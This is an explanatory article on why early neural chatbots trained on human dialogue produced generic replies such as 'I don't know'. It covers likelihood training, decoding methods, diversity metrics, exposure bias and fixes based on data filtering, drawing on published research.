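# Generic replies in dialogue models and the rewards designed to prevent them

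## Chatbots trained on human dialogue and their generic replies

A dialogue model is a computer program that takes a message, sometimes with the conversation before it, and produces the next line. Around 2015, several research groups built such models by training neural networks on millions of lines of human conversation, and found that the networks answered very different messages with the same few phrases, such as "I don't know" or "I'm sorry". These are generic replies. A generic reply fits almost any message, so it contains little that is specific to the one it answers. This failure became a standard argument for training dialogue models on rewards. A reward is a score that a rule gives to a finished reply or dialogue, and training adjusts the model to raise that score.

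Chatbots used stock phrases before they used neural networks. ELIZA, which Joseph Weizenbaum described in 1966, searched the user's sentence for keywords and applied a hand-written rule when it found one. Otherwise, it gave a generic response or repeated an earlier line, according to Jiwei Li's Stanford dissertation *Teaching Machines to Converse* (2020). ELIZA's programmer had included its stock phrases deliberately, whereas the neural networks of 2015 produced replies like "I don't know" without anyone having written them in.

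### From translation to neural networks

The idea of learning replies from recorded conversation took shape in *Data-Driven Response Generation in Social Media* (Ritter, Cherry and Dolan, 2011), which treated the task as translation. Ritter and colleagues collected about 1.3 million Twitter conversations and trained translation software on the first two messages of each, treating the post as a sentence in one language and the reply as its translation. The software learns which short phrases tend to go together and assembles its output from them. At first, it learned to repeat the post. It answered a post about a soup that "smells gorgeous" with nearly the same sentence, ending "and you smell gorgeous!", because the words most strongly associated with a post are the words of the post itself. To reduce this, Ritter and colleagues had to filter out overlapping phrase pairs and penalise repetition.

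Ritter and colleagues' system did surprisingly well, with raters preferring its reply to the real human one in about 15% of 200 cases. To test whether a reply like "lol" is a good enough answer to anything, the researchers also compared the system with replies drawn at random from those that occurred at least twice in the training data. Raters preferred the system's tailored reply 88% of the time. This is evidence against common replies picked at random, but a common reply that a model has picked to suit the message is harder to beat.

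Researchers adopted neural networks in stages. In *A Neural Network Approach to Context-Sensitive Generation of Conversational Responses* (2015), Sordoni, Galley and colleagues kept the translation system and used a neural network to rescore its candidate replies based on the earlier conversation. Raters somewhat preferred the results, but Sordoni and colleagues noted that the outputs tended to be "generic or commonplace".

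In *Neural Responding Machine for Short-Text Conversation*, Shang, Lu and Li (2015) trained neural networks to write their own replies, using 4.4 million pairs of posts and replies from Weibo, a Chinese service similar to Twitter. Each post had about 20 different replies. They removed trivial replies such as "wow" before training, and told raters to mark a merely general reply "neutral" at best. The raters marked 39% of the best network's replies "suitable" and 37% "neutral". "Neutral" also covered replies that would fit only in some special situation, so the 37% doesn't measure how many replies were generic. Shang and colleagues noticed, however, that their networks tended to give general replies and rarely produced details such as names and dates.

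The best-known of these systems came from Google and was described in *A Neural Conversational Model* (Vinyals and Le, 2015). Vinyals and Le trained one network on an IT helpdesk's chat logs and another on 62 million sentences from OpenSubtitles, a large and messy collection of film subtitles. The subtitle model generated replies stating that its name was Julia, that a cat has four legs and that the purpose of life is "to serve the greater good". Judges preferred it to CleverBot, a popular rule-based chatbot, on 97 of 200 questions, and preferred CleverBot on 60. Vinyals and Le still found the answers short and sometimes unsatisfying, and their published chats include several replies of "I don't know".

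### How such a network produces a reply

These models, called sequence-to-sequence networks, have two halves. The first half goes through the message one word at a time, updating a long list of numbers that summarizes the message so far. The second half starts from the finished summary and gives every word in its vocabulary (100,000 words in Vinyals and Le's subtitle model) a probability of being the first word of the reply. Some rule picks a word, which goes back in as input, and the network assigns new probabilities for the second word. This repeats until the rule picks a special end marker. Later versions, including some of Shang and colleagues', let the second half look back at individual words of the message, but they still produce the reply one word at a time.

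The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its words. For a message $x$ and a reply $y$ made up of the words $y_1, \dots, y_n$, with the end marker as the last of them:

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} p(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}, x)$$

Likelihood training makes the human replies in the training data as probable as possible under this formula. In practice, the computer adds the logarithms of the probabilities, because a product of many small numbers soon becomes too small to handle, and slightly adjusts the network's internal numbers to raise the sum. At each step, the network receives the words the human wrote up to that point and is trained only to give the human's next word a higher probability.

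Serban, Lowe and colleagues (2015) write in *A Survey of Available Corpora for Building Data-Driven Dialogue Systems* that a model that generates replies word by word has to learn to simulate the speakers in its training data. Training gives the model probabilities over all possible replies, but a chatbot has to send one. The rule for choosing a reply from these probabilities is called decoding, and it matters a good deal to how generic the replies are.

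Greedy search takes the most probable word at every step. It is quick but can miss the most probable reply. Suppose the first word is "I" with probability 0.5 and "Nothing" with probability 0.3. The most probable continuation of "I" has probability 0.4, while the reply ends after "Nothing" with probability 0.9. Greedy search picks "I" and produces a reply with probability at most 0.20, although the reply "Nothing" has probability 0.27.

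Beam search reduces the risk by keeping several partial replies. With a beam of ten, the size Shang and colleagues used, the program extends each of its ten best partial replies by likely next words and keeps the ten best results. The finished replies form a candidate list, ranked by probability. Greedy search is beam search with a beam of one. Both are forms of most-probable decoding, which looks for the reply with the highest probability but is not certain to find it.

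Sampling instead draws each word at random in proportion to its probability, so a reply with a 2% probability turns up about twice in a hundred tries.

In *Building End-To-End Dialogue Systems Using Generative Hierarchical Neural Network Models*, Serban, Sordoni and colleagues (2015) trained networks on about 196,000 three-line exchanges from film scripts and had them generate the third line. With beam search, most of the lines were generic, typically "I don't know" or "I'm sorry". Lines sampled from the model did not have this problem. They contained many topic-specific words and often stayed on the subject. Serban and colleagues judged the samples by reading them and gave no count, so the evidence is informal, but it counts against blaming generic replies entirely on training.

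### Two automatic scores

To compare the quality of such systems, researchers borrowed a measure from translation called BLEU, which Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002) introduced in *Bleu*. BLEU scores a program's output by how many of its words and short word sequences also occur in one or more human reference texts, and it penalises output that is too short.

Scoring by shared words makes sense for translation, since two good translations of a sentence usually share many words, but two good replies may share none. Shang and colleagues refused to use BLEU for that reason. In their example, someone posts about eating a fish sandwich, and one reader objects that it is eleven in the morning while another asks which restaurant. Sordoni and colleagues used BLEU, but first gathered several acceptable replies to each message to serve as references. Even so, real human replies scored only 6.08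 out of 100, against 3.21 for the translation system and 0.33 for replies picked at random. These scores rank the three in the right order, but a difference of half a point between two chatbots is weak evidence about which one a person would rather talk to.

BLEU also doesn't measure whether a model keeps repeating itself. To measure this, *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models* (Li, Galley and colleagues, 2015) used two ratios. Distinct-1 is the number of different words in all of a model's replies divided by the total number of words, and distinct-2 is the number of different word pairs divided by the same total. A model that answered a hundred messages with "I don't know" would produce 300 words, only three of them different, for a distinct-1 of 0.01. The paper's ordinary likelihood-trained network, with beam search, had a distinct-1 of 0.023 on Twitter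 messages, and a network of the same kind scored 0.0056 on film dialogue.

Distinct-n measures only variety. On the Twitter messages, the older translation approach had a distinct-2 of 0.351, over three times the network's 0.107, but a lower BLEU score. Random words would have an even higher distinct-2 than the translation approach.

### "What is your name?" "I don't know."

Li and colleagues trained a network on 20 million pairs of lines from OpenSubtitles and ran beam search with a very wide beam of 200. They printed part of the resulting lists of candidate replies, which show the problem of generic replies more clearly than an average would. The figures below are average log-probabilities, so a number closer to zero means a more probable reply.

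| Message | Top of the list | Further down |
|---|---|---|
| What is your name? | I don't know. (−0.91) / I don't know! (−0.92) / I don't know, sir. (−0.92) / Oh, my god! (−0.97) | My name is Robert. (−1.55) / My name is John. (−1.58) |
| How old are you? | I don't know. (−0.79) / I'm fine. (−1.06) / I'm all right. (−1.17) / I'm not sure. (−1.17) | Twenty-five. (−1.64) / Five. (−1.66) / Eight. (−1.71) |
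| What are you doing? | I don't know. (−0.86) / I don't know! (−1.03) / Nothing. (−1.06) | I'm going home. (−1.09) / I'm talking to you. (−1.10) |

The gaps are large for the first two questions. If the scores are natural logarithms averaged over the words of a reply, the network gave the words of "I don't know" a typical probability of about 0.40 when someone asked its name, and the words of "My name is Robert" about 0.21. For "What are you doing?" the specific answers score much closer to the top. Li and colleagues picked the lower-ranked answers by hand, so the table doesn't show how many other dull replies ranked in between. It does show that the network had learned what an answer to a question about names looks like, but ranked that answer below "I don't know".

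Vinyals and Le's network, also trained on film subtitles, had answered the same question with "i'm julia". Little can be concluded from this difference, because the two networks differed in size and training, and Vinyals and Le showed selected chats. However, Li and colleagues report that greedy search gave more varied replies to Twitter messages than their wide beam search did, which they attribute to greedy search making more errors when searching for the most probable reply.

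In Li and colleagues' subtitle data, 0.45% of the training sentences contained the words "I don't know". Four replies made up 32% of the ordinary network's output: "Oh my god", "I don't know", a longer version ending "what you are talking about", and a sentence doubting that something was a good idea. Dividing one figure by the other doesn't give a meaningful rate of amplification, because the first counts any sentence containing "I don't know", while the second counts four specific replies, two of which don't contain those words. The test messages also came from a separate collection of film scripts. Still, these differences could hardly explain such a large gap unless "Oh my god" were extremely common in film dialogue.

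Li and colleagues' network gave reasonable answers to simple messages such as "How are you doing?" but began producing stock phrases as the messages became more complex. For example, it replied to "I'm losing my grip" by saying that it did not know what the other person was talking about.

### What the designers wanted

Sordoni and colleagues wanted systems that could "keep conversations active and engaging", and Li and colleagues wanted coherent, diverse and interesting replies. The groups hoped for relevant, informative replies that would give the other person something to respond to. Likelihood training has no term for any of these qualities. The groups used it as a stand-in because recorded conversations, such as film dialogue, were plentiful and included a reply to every line, whereas nobody had a formula for an engaging conversation.

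Vinyals and Le write in their abstract that their model converses well "despite optimizing the wrong objective function". They explain that people usually communicate to exchange information and pursue longer-term aims, which predicting the next step does not capture. In *Teaching Machines to Converse*, Li objects that training deals with one turn at a time, although human conversations run to tens or hundreds of turns. On that view, "I don't know" is a bad reply, however well it fits as the next line, because it ends the conversation.

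Human raters can also favor generic replies when they see one reply at a time. In *Generative Deep Neural Networks for Dialogue*, Serban, Charlin and colleagues (2016) compared an ordinary network with one they had designed to give more varied replies. When the preceding conversation was short, raters chose the ordinary network's reply 42.5% of the time and the other's 32.3%, but with longer conversations the preference reversed. Serban and colleagues attributed the result for short conversations to the ordinary network's very generic replies, which are reasonable in many situations but would bore a user over a whole dialogue. This explanation is plausible, but the boredom is an inference because the raters never took part in a dialogue.

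If likelihood was the wrong target, the remedy was to replace it with one closer to the real goal. Li and colleagues first used a mutual information score to choose among finished candidate replies. This score favours replies that are more probable after the given message than they are in general. In 2016, Li and another group of colleagues went further and defined a reward based on the qualities of a good conversation.

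## Why the single most probable reply is often a generic one

With unlimited data and a large enough network, likelihood training would teach a model to assign "I don't know" a probability equal to how often people say it. Decoding that always picks the most probable reply could still return it every time.

### What likelihood training aims for

Suppose that people answer a certain message with the reply $y$ in a share $p(y)$ of cases, and that a model gives this reply the probability $q(y)$. Training raises the average log-probability of the human replies, which over a very large number of examples comes to

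$$\sum_y p(y)\log q(y) = \sum_y p(y)\log p(y) - \sum_y p(y)\log \frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

The first sum on the right depends only on what people say. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero if the model's probabilities equal the human ones and positive otherwise. The model therefore scores best by matching the human probabilities. Training one word at a time gives the same result, because the log-probability of a reply is the sum of the log-probabilities of its words.

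Suppose people answer "What are you doing?" with "I don't know" 2% of the time, and otherwise give one of 980 specific replies, each with a probability of 0.1%. A model that matches these probabilities assigns people's replies an average log probability of −6.85, using natural logarithms. If it raised "I don't know" to 10% and lowered the other replies in proportion, the average would fall to −6.90, and further training would push the 10% back down.

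Real networks have limited data and capacity, and some ranked "I don't know" above other replies even on their training data. Generic replies can occur without this additional fault.

### How a 2% reply becomes the only reply

Although the model in this example is perfect, most-probable decoding always answers "I don't know" when someone asks what it is doing. That reply has a probability of 2%, while no specific reply has more than 0.1%. The specific replies together account for the other 98%, so sampling would almost always produce one of them.

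If the next message is "Where were you last night?", the specific replies change, but "I don't know" still fits. If it were the most probable reply to each of a hundred such messages, with a probability of 2%, always choosing the most probable reply would produce it a hundred times, while sampling would produce it about twice. It could be even rarer and still come first, because it only has to be more common than any other exact sentence. If people said it once in 500 replies and split the rest evenly among 998 specific replies, it would have a probability of 0.2% and each of the others 0.1%.

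Differences in wording make it easier for a generic reply to be the most probable one. Suppose that "I don't know" has a probability of 2%, and that 100 specific replies, each with a probability of 0.1%, are different ways of saying that the speaker is going home. Together, the specific replies have a probability of 10%. But decoding compares the probabilities of individual sentences rather than meanings, so "I don't know" still ranks above each of them.

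The most probable outcome can be atypical outside language too. *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues, 2024), a survey of text generation methods, gives the example of a coin that lands heads 51% of the time. The most probable sequence of 100 flips is all heads, but we would expect a nearly even mix of heads and tails.

Eikema and Aziz (2020) point out in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?* that the most probable reply is the best choice if a reply counts as correct only when it matches the human reference exactly. In the example, "I don't know" would match a person's actual reply 2% of the time, and any specific reply only 0.1% of the time. A chatbot graded this way should always say "I don't know", but exact matching is not what people want from a chatbot.

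Scores published by Li and colleagues suggest that real networks can resemble the example. Asked "What is your name?", their network gave each part of "I don't know." a typical probability of 0.40. If the full stop and the end marker count as parts, the whole five-part reply has a probability of about 1%. By the same calculation, "My name is Robert." has about 0.01%. So the top-ranked reply had only a small share of the total probability. Even a perfect model might rank the two replies in this order, because names vary so much that few speakers would answer "Robert".

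In *Importance of Search and Evaluation Strategies in Neural Dialogue Modeling*, Kulikov and Miller (2018) found that human replies were far less probable under their network than the most probable replies it could find by beam search. In live conversations, the average log-probability was −42.95 for human replies and −7.26 for those found by beam search. This gap may mean that the network was poor and should have given human replies a higher probability, as Kulikov and Miller concluded, but even a perfect model would give a low probability to any one human reply if thousands were possible. On held-out conversations, their network gave the words of human replies a typical probability of about 1 in 25. At that rate, a thirteen-word reply would have a log-probability of about −42, so −42.95 is roughly what one would expect for an ordinary human sentence.

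### Search errors can make replies more varied

A search error, which is a failure to find the most probable output, can help a chatbot. Suppose that of 1,000 replies, 20 are "I don't know", the most common reply, and the other 980 are specific. Suppose also that 300 of the specific replies begin with "I'm", more than with any other word, and that only "I don't know" begins with "I". Greedy search then picks "I'm" (30%) over "I" (2%) as the first word. It can no longer reach "I don't know", so it produces a specific reply.

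A wide beam also keeps "I". As the replies get longer, the 30% behind "I'm" splits among "I'm going", "I'm talking" and many others, until each finished reply has 0.1%. "I don't know" still has 2% when it is finished, so the search returns it. The probabilities of partial replies of the same length cannot add up to more than 100%, so at most 50 of them can have 2% or more, and a beam of 50 would never drop "I don't know".

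Li and colleagues' results on Twitter messages fit this account, because the more thorough search produced less varied replies. When greedy search replaced beam search with a beam of 200, distinct-1 rose from 0.023 to 0.032 and distinct-2 from 0.107 to 0.148. The BLEU score also rose slightly, from 4.31 to 4.51.

Kulikov and Miller trained a network on Persona-Chat, a collection of conversations between people playing assigned characters, and had human raters chat with it. Beam search scored higher than greedy search, at an estimated 2.70 out of 4 against 2.30 after adjusting for strict and lenient raters. Its replies were also more varied, with a distinct-1 of 0.56 against 0.47.

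Three differences could explain the apparent conflict. Kulikov and Miller used a beam of only five because smaller beams had worked better in early tests. Their beam search also discarded replies that repeated a word sequence, while their greedy search produced the reply "I love hiking, I love hiking, I love hiking." They calculated distinct-1 within each conversation, so a stock phrase used once in every conversation would not have lowered it. Their experiment is good evidence for a small beam that blocks repetition, but it doesn't contradict the finding that a very wide beam ranks the same few replies highest.

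Sampling allows a cleaner test because it changes only the decoding, not the trained network. When Serban and colleagues sampled from their film-script networks, the generic lines disappeared. They had suggested that these lines were caused by scarce data, the large share of punctuation and pronouns in the training text, and short contexts. All three would have affected the samples too, so they cannot explain why beam search and sampling gave such different results.

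In *Latent Variable Dialogue Models and their Diversity*, Cao and Clark (2017) trained a network on film subtitles and gave it 200 prompts. Only 35% of its replies were unique when they used beam search with a beam of two, compared with 78% when they used a form of sampling.

Cao and Clark did not use plain sampling because it gave them "meaningless jumbles of words". One of its replies to an offer to do some research and send an email was "because i'm hotel." They therefore lowered the temperature, which makes sampling favour probable words more strongly. At their setting of 0.35, a word that was four times as probable as another became about fifty times as probable. Sampling largely removed the repetition, but human judges still accepted only about 1.2 of every five sampled replies.

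### Evidence from machine translation

Translation researchers have studied the most probable output more closely, using networks that work in the same way. In *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) found a way to search for the most probable translation without errors. Every added word lowers a translation's probability, so their program could abandon any partial translation that was already less probable than the best complete one. This ruled out an enormous number of possibilities without checking each one.

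In a test of an English-to-German translation network on 2,169 sentences, the most probable translation was empty for 51.8% of them, meaning that the network scored stopping before the first word above any actual translation.

| Search method | Sentences where it missed the most probable translation | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy search | 73.6% | 29.3 |
| Beam search, beam of 10 | 57.7% | 30.3 |
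| Exact search | 0% | 2.1 |

Beam search worked well in translation because it usually failed to find the most probable output. When Stahlberg and Byrne required translations to be at least a quarter as long as the source sentence, many of the results were still much too short. Part of the problem is therefore a general bias towards short outputs, which also favours replies such as "I don't know". But an empty translation is always wrong, so it can rank highly only because of some fault in the network or its data. "I don't know" can rank highly without such a fault, because people do say it.

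Eikema and Aziz measured how often a translation network's beam search output appears among its own samples. They trained networks to translate between English and each of German, Nepali and Sinhala, and drew 1,000 samples for each sentence. On news text, the beam search output for English and German appeared among the samples for only 44% to 49% of sentences. For Nepali and Sinhala, with much less training data and unfamiliar test text, the figure was 5% to 8%. On held-out sentences from the training sources, it ranged from 54% to 92%. A translation with a probability of 0.5% would almost always appear in 1,000 samples, so most of the missing outputs were less probable than that. By comparison, "I don't know" in the example above would appear about 20 times.

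Eikema and Aziz also compared sentence lengths and word frequencies. The samples were close to human translations on both, while the beam search outputs differed more and were usually too short. This suggests that likelihood training had captured human patterns fairly well and that decoding then distorted them. But a typical single sample was a worse translation than the beam search output. On German news text, the samples averaged 20.5 on METEOR, another score for similarity to a human translation, while beam search scored 34.9.

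Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023) argue in *MAP's not dead yet* that even a perfectly trained model can have a bad most probable output. They imagine training data in which a small share of the outputs has been replaced, each by one of ten bad texts. If a sentence has 20 equally good translations, a bad text becomes the most probable output only when bad texts replace more than a third of the data. A scientific paper, however, might have $2^{100}$ equally good abstracts, each with a tiny probability. One bad example in a trillion would then be more than enough to make a bad text the most probable output, although sampling from the model would produce a bad text only about once in a trillion tries.

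The same arithmetic applies to "I don't know", even though it is not an error in the data, because probability is divided among a huge number of specific replies but only a few stock phrases. If this argument is right, the problem should be worst for open-ended messages. Yoshida and colleagues found this pattern in LLaMA-7B, a general language model that Meta released in 2023. Its most probable response was empty for 70.7% of 1,000 prompts, and most of the exceptions were factual questions with a single answer. Li and colleagues' chatbot similarly resorted to stock phrases as messages became more complex.

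### Should one find a better objective instead of sampling?

Li and colleagues knew that sampling would produce more variety. In a footnote, they rejected both sampling and greedy search's errors, writing that researchers should "find a proper objective and optimize it exactly" instead of adding noise to an inadequate one.

Greedy search gives more varied replies only because it fails to find the most probable one. Welleck and colleagues give sampling a separate aim, which is to produce each output as often as a chosen distribution does. Drawing each word according to its probability achieves this exactly. If a chatbot is supposed to talk like the people in its training data, sampling from a perfect model would give each reply as often as they do, while always choosing the most probable reply would change those frequencies.

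Li and colleagues were right that the highest probability is a poor objective, since Stahlberg and Byrne's exact search made translations much worse. In *If Beam Search is the Answer, What was the Question?*, Meister, Vieira and Cotterell (2020) looked for an objective that would explain why beam search works. They showed that greedy search is equivalent to maximizing probability with a very heavy penalty on words less probable than the best one available at that step, and that a similar penalty gives beam search. Exact search with penalties of this kind produced translations about as good as beam search did. Such an objective is close to what Li and colleagues had asked for, although the experiments covered only translation.

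Yoshida and colleagues propose still searching for the most probable output, but only among outputs with a desired property. When they fixed the length of translations in advance at a large enough value, the most probable translations were nearly always fluent and relevant. For chatbots, the property would have to be specificity, which is much harder to check than length.

These results concern the objective used to choose a reply. Li and colleagues used the word "objective" for both training and choosing a reply, but their remedy, the mutual information score, changed only how the reply was chosen. Their results are therefore a stronger argument against choosing the most probable reply than against likelihood training.

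Their objection to noise did matter in practice in 2015, and another example from Yoshida and colleagues shows why. A model writes 100-word stories in which each word has a one-in-ten chance of being misspelled. A sampled story would contain ten errors on average, and only about one in 38,000 would have none. The most probable story would have no errors, since the correct spelling is the most likely choice for every word. A network that gives a little probability to many unsuitable words has the same problem, and one would expect it to produce jumbles like Cao and Clark's. Sampling became a practical way to avoid generic replies only with better networks, including those behind the large chatbots that later used it.

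### Exposure bias

Researchers also blamed likelihood training for a different problem. During training, a network predicts each word from earlier words written by humans, a method that *Energy-Based Models with Applications to Speech and Language Processing* (2024) and many other works call teacher forcing. When it generates text, it has to continue from its own words instead. Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015) named this mismatch exposure bias in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*. They argued that a network never trained on its own mistakes cannot handle them well, so one bad word leads to others.

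An earlier remedy was to feed the network some of its own words during training while still teaching it to predict the human's next word. Ranzato and colleagues noted that if the human sentence is "I took a long walk" and the network has produced "I took a walk", it is then trained to produce "walk" a second time. They instead had the network write part or all of an output itself and used the finished output's BLEU score as a reward. Exposure bias thus became another reason to train on rewards, separate from dull replies.

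Later measurements suggest that exposure bias was a smaller problem than many researchers had assumed. In *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2019) trained a network on Wikipedia articles and had it continue either human text or text it had sampled itself. Starting from human text improved automatic scores for quality and variety by less than 1%, with little sign of a larger benefit from longer openings. The network recovered fairly well even when the researchers shuffled the words of the human text. These results apply to sampled text, however. Eikema and Aziz argue that most-probable decoding makes exposure bias worse, because it leads the network into text less like its training data.

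A network can give a generic first reply without exposure bias. When a person sends the first message, the network chooses its first word from human text alone, as it did in training. If it then continues "I" with "don't" and "know", it is following one of the most common sequences in its data. The perfect model in the example has the right probabilities after every possible beginning, so it has no exposure bias, but its most probable reply is still "I don't know". Exposure bias could matter more later in a conversation, once the network has to respond to a history that includes its own dull replies.

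## What the training data and the fitted models contributed

Choosing the most probable reply can produce "I don't know" even with a perfect model. Some researchers looked for further causes in the training data, while others examined the trained networks and found them far from perfect.

### One-to-many and many-to-one

A message can have many good replies with unrelated meanings, and a single reply such as "yes" or "I don't know" can follow many different messages. *Improving Neural Conversational Models with Entropy-Based Data Filtering* (Csaky, Purgai and Recski, 2019) calls these the one-to-many and many-to-one problems.

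A line of dialogue can have many suitable replies, which is known as the one-to-many problem. Lee, Lee and Gan (2025), in *Modeling the One-to-Many Property in Open-Domain Dialogue with LLMs*, take an example from DailyDialog, a collection of everyday conversations for learners of English. One speaker says that an airline is offering discount tickets on a honeymoon package "in...", and the other has to react. Five language models suggested the Maldives, Japan, Fiji, Bali and Hawaii. Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Neural Response Generation Models Prefer Universal Replies?*, note that someone who hears "I would add Metropolis to the list" might praise the film, mention its director or ask whether it is based on a book. Translations vary much less, and the two French translations they give of the same sentence differ only in how they express "would add".

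Missing context makes both problems worse. If a network sees only the message $x$ and not the situation $c$ in which someone said it, the best it can do is to average over the situations:

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_c p(c \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, c)$$

Suppose people ask "What are you going to do?" in 50 equally common situations. In each, 10% of people give a specific reply that fits only that situation, and 2% say "I don't know". A network given both the question and the situation would rank the specific reply first. If it is given only the question, it has to assign each of the 50 specific replies 0.2%, so "I don't know" ranks above them at 2%.

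Giving the network more of the conversation should therefore help, but only if it uses it. In *Do Neural Dialog Systems Use the Conversation History Effectively?*, Sankar, Subramanian and colleagues (2019) altered the earlier conversation in ten ways, such as by removing or reordering lines. On four collections of dialogues, the common types of network were rarely sensitive to most of these changes. It would be odd if the order and even the presence of earlier lines hardly mattered to the next one, although earlier lines may sometimes be irrelevant.

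In film subtitles, the "message" and the "reply" may not belong together. OpenSubtitles does not record who is speaking, so Li and colleagues treated every line as a reply to the one before it, even though the same character might have spoken both. *Filtering Noisy Dialogue Corpora by Connectivity and Content Relatedness* (2020) identifies scene changes and flashbacks as other sources of mismatched pairs. A network trained on such pairs can learn only which lines are common in general.

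### Shuffled translations

Wei, Lu and colleagues (2017), in *Why Do Neural Dialog Systems Generate Short and Meaningless Replies?*, tried to reproduce the chatbots' problem in a translation system. They randomly shuffled the German sentences among some of 5.8 million English-German sentence pairs, so that an English sentence came with an unrelated German one. They trained the same type of network on versions of this data with 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the pairs shuffled, and on 221,000 pairs of lines from film scripts.

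Besides length, they measured the negative log-probability and entropy of the words in the output. Negative log-probability is low if the words are common in the training data, and entropy is low if the outputs use a small set of words.

| Text | Average length in words | Length relative to human text | Negative log-probability | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human dialogue | 14.40 | 100% | 8.79 | 8.91 |
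| Dialogue network | 11.70 | 81.3% | 8.08 | 7.92 |
| Human translations | 21.47 | 100% | 11.4 | 10.2 |
| Translation network, no shuffling | 21.24 | 98.9% | 11.1 | 9.98 |
| 25% shuffled | 21.02 | 97.9% | 10.9 | 9.81 |
| 50% shuffled | 20.73 | 96.6% | 10.8 | 9.66 |
| 75% shuffled | 19.89 | 92.6% | 10.6 | 9.39 |
| 100% shuffled | 15.88 | 74.0% | 9.34 | 4.46 |

All three measures fell with every increase in shuffling. At 75% shuffling, the translation network's words were about as bland as the chatbot's, compared with human text of the same kind. The translation network's negative log-probability and entropy were both 0.8 lower than in human text, while the chatbot's were 0.7 and 1.0 lower. But the translation network's outputs were still 93% as long as human translations, while the chatbot's replies were only 81% as long as human ones.

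Going from 75% to 100% shuffled pairs had by far the largest effect. When a quarter of the pairs are intact, a few correct translations share a quarter of the probability and millions of unrelated sentences share the rest, so a correct translation is usually still the most probable output. BLEU fell only from 27.2 to 17.2. Once all the pairs are shuffled, the English sentence contains no information about the German one. A perfect model would ignore it, and most-probable decoding would return the same German sentence every time. The network came close to this. Its output had an entropy of 4.46, which is what 22 equally common words would give if the logarithms are to base 2, and the average output was 16 words long.

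The experiment is good evidence that weakening the link between input and output is enough to make a network's output shorter and blander. It is less clear whether this happens in chatbots. A shuffled translation is wrong, whereas all five honeymoon destinations are good replies, so the shuffled data is more like mismatched subtitles than ordinary conversation. Wei and colleagues also did not vary the decoding, so their results don't show whether sampling would have restored the lost variety. The comparison between dialogue and normal translation is even weaker evidence, because the translation data was 26 times larger. Wei and colleagues concluded only that the lack of a close match between messages and replies could be one cause of generic replies.

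### An attempt to derive generic replies from the loss

Wu and colleagues looked for a mathematical reason in the loss, the quantity that training lowers. They split it into a part for choosing the words of a reply and a part for putting them in order:

$$-\log p(y \mid x) = -\log p(S(y) \mid x) - \log p(y \mid S(y), x)$$

Here $S(y)$ is the set of words in the reply $y$. The equation is exact, because a reply determines its own set of words.

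For word choice, they consider a message with $K$ human replies and assume that the words of a reply are independent of one another given the message. The network then does best by giving each word a probability equal to its frequency across the $K$ replies, so words like "I" and "film" get higher probabilities than "director" and "background". They also derive an upper limit that falls as $K$ grows, so messages with many different replies are harder to learn.

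For word order, the rules of probability give

$$\log p(y \mid S(y), x) = \log p(y \mid S(y)) + \log \frac{p(x \mid y)}{p(x \mid S(y))}$$

The first term on the right describes how natural this order of the words is, whatever the message. Only the fraction depends on the message. To simplify it, Wu and colleagues assume that every specific reply follows $K$ different messages equally often, so that $p(x \mid y) = 1/K$. They also assume that generic replies consist only of common words and that the number of messages they fit grows with the size of the dataset. From this they argue that generic replies take up nearly all the probability once the words are given. The whole expression then reduces to

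$$\log \frac{p(y \mid S(y))}{p(y \mid S(y)) + K\epsilon}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a very small number. The message $x$ no longer appears, and they conclude that this part of training mainly teaches the network grammar.

This derivation falls well short of a proof. It eliminates the message by giving $p(x \mid y)$ the same value for every specific reply, which assumes much of the conclusion. It also counts generic replies that use only some of the words in $S(y)$, although $S(y)$ is by definition the complete set. More importantly, the human probabilities still minimize the loss after it is split into two parts. The derivation is more useful as a guess that a limited network first learns common words and grammatical order.

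Wu and colleagues used the analysis to motivate a ranking penalty. For each message $x$ and human reply $y$, they draw another reply $y^-$ at random from the training data and minimize

$$-\log p(y \mid x) + \lambda \max\{0,\; \log p(y^- \mid x) - \log p(y \mid x) + \gamma\}$$

The penalty is zero if the human reply's log-probability is higher than the random reply's by at least $\gamma$. Otherwise, training raises the probability of the human reply and lowers that of the random one. The paper's formulas for the gradient have these two cases the wrong way round. Generic replies turn up often in random draws, so training often lowers their probability. Common words tend to occur in both replies, so the two differ mainly in their rarer words.

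A test of the penalty used six million message-reply pairs from Douban, a Chinese social network. Three people labelled the replies to 100 messages. The penalty raised the share of informative replies from 27% to 36% and lowered the share of merely acceptable ones, a category that included generic replies, from 21% to 15%. Nearly half of the replies were still unusable. Distinct-2 rose from 0.285 to 0.358.

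The penalty also improved the network's predictions of human replies it had not seen in training. Perplexity, the number of equally likely words that would be as hard to choose between, fell from 110 to 85.6. Likelihood training is meant to lower perplexity, so the ordinary network was still some way from reaching its training target, as well as having the wrong one.

### Removing generic lines from the data

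Csaky and colleagues left the loss alone and changed the data. Their filter measures how many different messages a reply follows. If $p(s \mid t)$ is the share of the reply $t$'s occurrences that come after the message $s$, the reply's entropy is

$$H(t) = -\sum_s p(s \mid t) \log_2 p(s \mid t)$$

A reply that always follows the same message has an entropy of 0, and one that follows two different messages once each has an entropy of 1. With the roles reversed, the formula measures how varied the replies to a message are. In DailyDialog, "yes." occurred 173 times and had the highest entropy of any message, at 7.06, followed by "thank you." and "why?"

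They removed pairs with an entropy above 1, filtering by the reply, the message or both. Filtering by reply removed 7.0% of the pairs, and filtering by message removed 5.6%. They also tried first grouping lines with similar meanings, so that all versions of "How are you?" would count as one, but the groups were noisy and matching identical lines worked better.

When Csaky and colleagues stopped training at the point of best prediction on held-out data, filtering by reply improved 16 of 17 automatic scores. The average reply grew from 8.6 to 10.9 words. Filtering by message mostly didn't help. The researchers had expected the many-to-one problem to matter less in training than the one-to-many problem, but removing replies that follow many messages helped more. However, their filter could not test the one-to-many problem properly. Of the 72,000 different messages in DailyDialog, 60,000 have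 only one recorded reply, so their entropy is zero even if people could answer them in many ways.

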